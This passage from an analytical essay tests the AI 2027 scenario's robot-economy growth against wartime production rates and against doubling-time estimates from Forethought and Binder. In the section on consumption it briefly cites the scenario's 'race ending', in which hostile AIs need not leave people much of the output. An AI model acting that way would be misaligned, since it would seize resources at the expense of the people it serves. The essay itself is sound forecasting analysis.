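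Twelve million a year is also 60 times the 200,000 that Epoch assumes for the end of 2027. The table shows how long that 60-fold rise would take at the growth rates in Epoch's four Second World War cases.

| Wartime case | Growth in output per year | Time to grow 60-fold |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber | 4.65-fold | 2.7 years |
| US tanks | 4.47-fold | 2.7 years |
| US fighter planes | 2.8-fold | 4.0 years |
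| Soviet tanks | 1.91-fold | 6.3 years |

If production grew as fast as American wartime output of rubber and fighters did, the rise would take about 2.7 to 4 years, but the scenario allows about one. Superintelligence would have to run the expansion roughly three to four times as fast as the wartime planners did. AI 2027 assumes a larger speed-up, fivefold, which would cut the time to between six and ten months.

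The test is more favorable to AI 2027 when it starts from 200,000 humanoids a year than from Kokotajlo's earlier figure of 10,000, because a hundredfold wartime increase then reaches 20 million a year instead of one million. Ordinary growth before superintelligence therefore makes a large difference, and a later superintelligence would have more factories and suppliers to work with.

However, the whole supply chain has to speed up. Converting car plants in two or three months would achieve little if the makers of reducers still needed three years to expand 24-fold, and they depend on their own machine-tool suppliers. Wartime growth rates already include some of these delays, as Kokotajlo argues, but even the fastest is less than a fivefold increase in a year, so better management alone is unlikely to increase the production of reducers 24-fold.

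### Which robots to build

So far this section has treated every robot as a humanoid, but AI 2027 does not. The world already makes about four million drones and wheeled robots a month. If simple machines like these counted, the scenario's million robots a month would be a quarter of current output.

The share of humanoids matters more than the total number of robots. If one robot in ten were a humanoid, factories would need to make 1.2 million humanoids a year. That is still more than twice as many as could be built with today's supply of reducers, but only six times the assumed production at the end of 2027. A sixfold increase would take 14 to 21 months at the rates at which wartime production of rubber and fighters grew, and a modest speed-up would fit it into a year. The other nine-tenths might still be difficult to make, depending on how many were drones and how many were precision machine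 tools.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that humanoids make sense as the main robot design, since billions of people who can follow instructions already exist. An AI designing robots from scratch could drop whatever is wasteful about the human body, perhaps in favour of small, extendible bodies with long arms, or four legs with wheels for feet. The essay expects some humanoids for special purposes, but not as the most common type. It isn't sceptical about speed, since it predicts crude nanotechnology earlier than AI 2027 does.

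In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that it should have put less emphasis on humanoids, but still saw a role for them. The author argued that humanoids under superintelligent control would be better all-round workers than people, and could switch between many tasks and look after themselves. If the AIs could mass-produce only a few designs at first, the author added, they should probably start with humanoids for their flexibility and add specialised machines later.

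Starting with humanoids means starting with a robot whose parts are especially scarce. Their flexibility is an advantage while nobody knows which jobs will need doing, but there will be plenty of flexible human workers in 2028. Wheels would remove the need for large reducers in the hips and knees, though the arms would still need theirs. Four legs help less than one might expect, since Epoch AI estimates the current limit for four-legged robots at 750,000 a year. Simple grippers look more promising, because the company Physical Intelligence has already used them for high-precision tasks. A robot designed to use fewer scarce parts would still be a new product, and engineers would have to find out how long it lasted before a factory began making a million a month.

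## Whether a robot economy could double in a year

Even if the first million robots a month arrived several years late, the robot economy could still double every year from then on.

Today a company that builds a second factory has to find people to staff it, because it can't manufacture workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and he expects such AI to be able to run robots too. Factories could then make robots to staff new factories, which would make more robots and equipment in turn, so growth would compound.

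### The weight of a car factory

Kokotajlo and colleagues start by observing that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. They had no weight for Tesla's Shanghai plant, so they estimated it from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 0.6 million tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would make its own weight in cars in about five months. They suspect the plant is lighter, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports.

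The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how quickly material passes through a car factory, which adds almost no weight to the steel, battery cells, glass and tyres it receives. A busy parcel depot probably handles its own weight in parcels much faster. To copy the car plant, the robot economy would also have to copy the steel mills, mines, power stations and parts suppliers behind it, none of which the plant makes. The authors don't estimate how much the share of these that serves the plant weighs, but if it weighed four times as much as the plant itself, five months would become about two years.

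They also think a robot economy could double in far less than a year, because some plants and insects double in weeks and bacteria in hours. They imagine an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a longer Forethought report whose treatment of the subject they "basically agree with", gives the example of duckweed, which can double in less than 48 hours. Forethought's shorter note, *The Industrial Explosion*, focuses on animals with brains, such as fruit flies, which double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. These examples are good evidence that physics allows very fast replication, but poor evidence about the late 2020s, because duckweed only has to copy itself, while a robot economy has to make things like turbines and gearboxes.

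### Forethought's two estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the shorter note, measure production in dollars instead of tons. According to Forethought, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output were new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would need about two years to double their stock.

The note prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but this doesn't affect their ratio. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses the same agency's data and puts the buildings and equipment of all American private industry at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of that.

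Forethought lengthens the doubling time a little because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also ignores wages, which are roughly half the cost of making equipment, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. It adds that better management by AI might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to about a year or less.

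The calculation leaves out two other things, which roughly cancel. If factories put new equipment to work as soon as they made it, growth would compound within the two years and the doubling would take about 17 months. But if a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, that would rise to about 22 months. A bigger weakness is that the ratio comes from manufacturing alone. Power generation needs much more capital for each dollar of output, so a robot economy that had to build its own power stations would grow more slowly than the ratio suggests.

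Forethought's other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the price of another one. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours, and with expert direction it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At that rate, a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for another in five months.

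However, the only factory cost in that price is the rent on existing space. Today's owners might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, owners would have to recover that cost in one year, which would make that part of a robot's price ten times higher. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building at the usual pace. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

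Forethought is right to give this method less weight. The $40,000 wage reflects how scarce workers are today, and it would fall once robots were plentiful. A short payback time also doesn't mean the whole economy grows quickly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy in his model takes about a year to double, because robots are a small part of what it has to copy.

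Forethought's summary gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Both figures assume that the owners reinvest everything. In the comments on Forethought's note, one of its authors acknowledged that if people went on consuming 80% of output, each doubling would take five times as long.

### Binder's calculation

Binder uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. With it, he projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

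Suppose an economy has two industries, a workshop and a group of steel mills. Each machine in the workshop makes two new machines a year, and each new machine needs 10 tonnes of steel. Each machine in the mills makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. If each industry has 50 machines, the mills make 1,000 tonnes in a year and the workshop turns it into 100 new machines, so the economy doubles from 100 machines to 200. Someone who looked only at the workshop would see 50 machines make another 50 in six months and would expect the economy to double twice as fast as it does, which is the mistake in the car-plant calculation.

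In this example, an even split between the two industries gives the fastest steady growth. Steel would run short if more of the machines were in the workshop and pile up if more were in the mills. Binder solves the same problem for the 402 industries in the American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. He uses other official data for the equipment and buildings in each industry and how fast they wear out. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

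He calculates that the robot economy would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which uses 398 of the industries, gives more detailed results and shows how much the doubling time depends on the assumptions. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times in months. "Emergency hours" means running factories close to round the clock.

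| What the calculation assumes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's factory hours | 15 months |
| Emergency hours | 11 months |
| Emergency hours, costlier mining and construction delays | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 26 months |

The third row assumes that materials are tied up in a building for six months on average before it comes into use. Since builders buy materials gradually, this corresponds to about a year of construction. Epoch AI thinks China could build faster than that, but construction usually takes longer in most Western countries.

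The last row depends on how much people choose to consume. In AI 2027's race ending, the AIs have no reason to give people a large share for long. Competition could also keep consumption low, even without hostile AI. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first has twice the output of the second.

Binder's estimate is the most thorough of those here because it includes the mills and power stations that the weight calculation leaves out. He also finds similar growth rates in the data for other rich countries. His estimate agrees with Forethought's, but the two are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its capital-stock method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series.

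Binder's article also understates how sensitive the result is to costs. It says that robots and chips ten times as expensive would not affect growth much. In Part 1, the doubling time at today's factory hours would rise from 15 months to just over two years if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing power.

Averages over whole industries can also hide a shortage of a specific component. One commenter on Part 1 expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that more spending could compensate for long lead times. But he accepted that his data might hide the problem because chips are grouped within a larger industry. The tables would not show the shortage of precision reducers either.

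All of these results depend on machines being able to do the work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder writes that the earlier parts assumed this. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him for Forethought's podcast in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the episode on an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, though Binder has an answer to the milder worry that a few jobs will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, they could leave the other nineteen to machines, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

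### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. The United States, for example, has many houses, shops and offices but makes few machine tools.

Suppose that only 10 of the 100 machines in the two-industry illustration start in the workshop. They make 20 new machines in the first year. If all new machines join the workshop, it makes 60 in the second year and 180 in the third. The total rises from 100 to 120, then 180, then 360. The first doubling takes a little over two years, and after that the economy doubles every year.

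*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates doubling times for the American economy, divided into 71 industries, while keeping people's consumption at its current level. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. At emergency hours, they take 2.4 years to double if new plants start work immediately, and about four years with realistic construction delays. The next doubling takes roughly two more years. Overall production also takes several years to double.

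These results don't directly contradict a robot economy that doubles every year, because AI 2027 describes the growth of the zones, which start small. A small automated sector can grow faster than its own machines would allow if the rest of the economy keeps sending it equipment. Binder's simplest model works this way, and it supports AI 2027's claim that trade with the human economy speeds up the early doublings.

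Binder's model gives less support to the claim that the zones could gain much by cannibalising existing equipment. Letting the model's planner demolish existing buildings and machines for their parts saves a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high recovery rate. Most of those buildings and machines are used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing. The scenario's AIs might care less about living standards, but apartment blocks would still be of little use to a robot factory.

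By 2030, about two years after superintelligence, AI 2027's robot economy has outgrown its zones and spread across large parts of the ocean. At that point in Binder's model, electricity output has not yet doubled once. His model has about 20 million robots after four years, while AI 2027's stated growth implies 30 to 50 million after two and a half. However, AI 2027's figure includes many machines besides humanoids.

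Binder assumes human-level AI, production methods from 2017 and no new technology, so he neither confirms nor refutes the scenario's first year. That year also relies heavily on AI-directed human labour, which his model leaves out. His results do show that the scenario requires superintelligence to speed up the expansion of the power supply as well as that of the robot factories.

### Mines and raw materials

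One reader of Forethought's note objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as demand rose. The reader added that a new mine typically takes more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would soon need more raw materials than mines could supply.

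One of the note's authors replied that a three-year construction time does not mean a three-year doubling time, because builders can work on many mines at once. If the number of robots doubled every year, each three-year round of construction could increase the number of mines eightfold. The author also asked how much of the usual delay was red tape, and how much faster crews could build if they worked day and night with ten times the budget.

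The reply is right about construction, but in each round the builders would have to start building enough mines for an economy eight times the current size, and pay for them years before they produced anything. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so the economy could probably afford this. The first three years are harder, because no new mine would be ready and the robots would depend on existing mines, stockpiles and scrap. Building many mines at once also wouldn't shorten the decade of exploration, which the AIs could avoid only by using deposits that geologists already know about.

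Kokotajlo and colleagues think that by the time the robot economy needs more minerals than human mines can supply, millions of superintelligences will have found new deposits and developed ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed.

Binder's figures suggest that running out of metal is not the main danger. Miners now dig copper ore that is about 0.5% copper, down from roughly 2% in 1900. If the economy grew tenfold, they would have to dig ore that is around 0.15% copper, which would take about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron would hardly be a problem. Over the first several doublings, costlier metal mining would lower Binder's estimate of growth, about 79% a year, by only about two percentage points.

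Oil is more limited, since building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the reserves. At today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. One reader of Forethought's note pointed out that a solar panel has to collect enough energy to make another panel before a solar-powered factory can copy itself. Another replied that nothing in physics requires this to take a year rather than a day or two. The first robot factories would have to use existing panels, though future panels may be able to collect the energy that quickly.

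### Whether superintelligence would go faster

Forethought and Binder both assume that AI is no better than capable people, so supporters of AI 2027 can reasonably argue that both underestimate how fast the economy could grow. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that, even without new science, the economy could double every four to eight months if AI reorganised production using methods that already exist or that American industry used in the past.

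Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices and payroll departments, and some comes from using cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Building a machine to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out. Older methods could also help if robots made labour cheap. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder is confident about the savings from leaving out offices but less sure how much cheaper engineers could make the machines.

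Growth could speed up further because manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their cost halves and their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and costs halved after every three doublings, the fourth would take six months.

In the comments, a reader who thought the note's scenario resembled AI 2027's argued that superintelligences would need fewer doublings because they would learn more from each experiment. One of Forethought's authors thought they might learn ten times as much from each robot built, but expected this to be a one-time gain, after which costs would fall along the usual curve. The reader replied that good engineers can get a bridge right on the first attempt, while earlier builders needed a thousand failures. The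 author agreed that superintelligence might find similarly large improvements in how it develops technology.

Construction time limits how fast a robot economy can grow, even with very productive machines. Suppose machines are productive enough to double an economy in about four months if new ones start work at once. If each machine takes six months to come into use, the economy doubles in a little over seven months. Making the machines twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with the six-month delay it falls only to about five months. A superintelligence that designed much better machines would therefore also have to install them much faster to get the full benefit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes AI removes all regulatory delays and robot crews build day and night, but it still allows time for concrete to set and for fixing faults in new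 chip factories.
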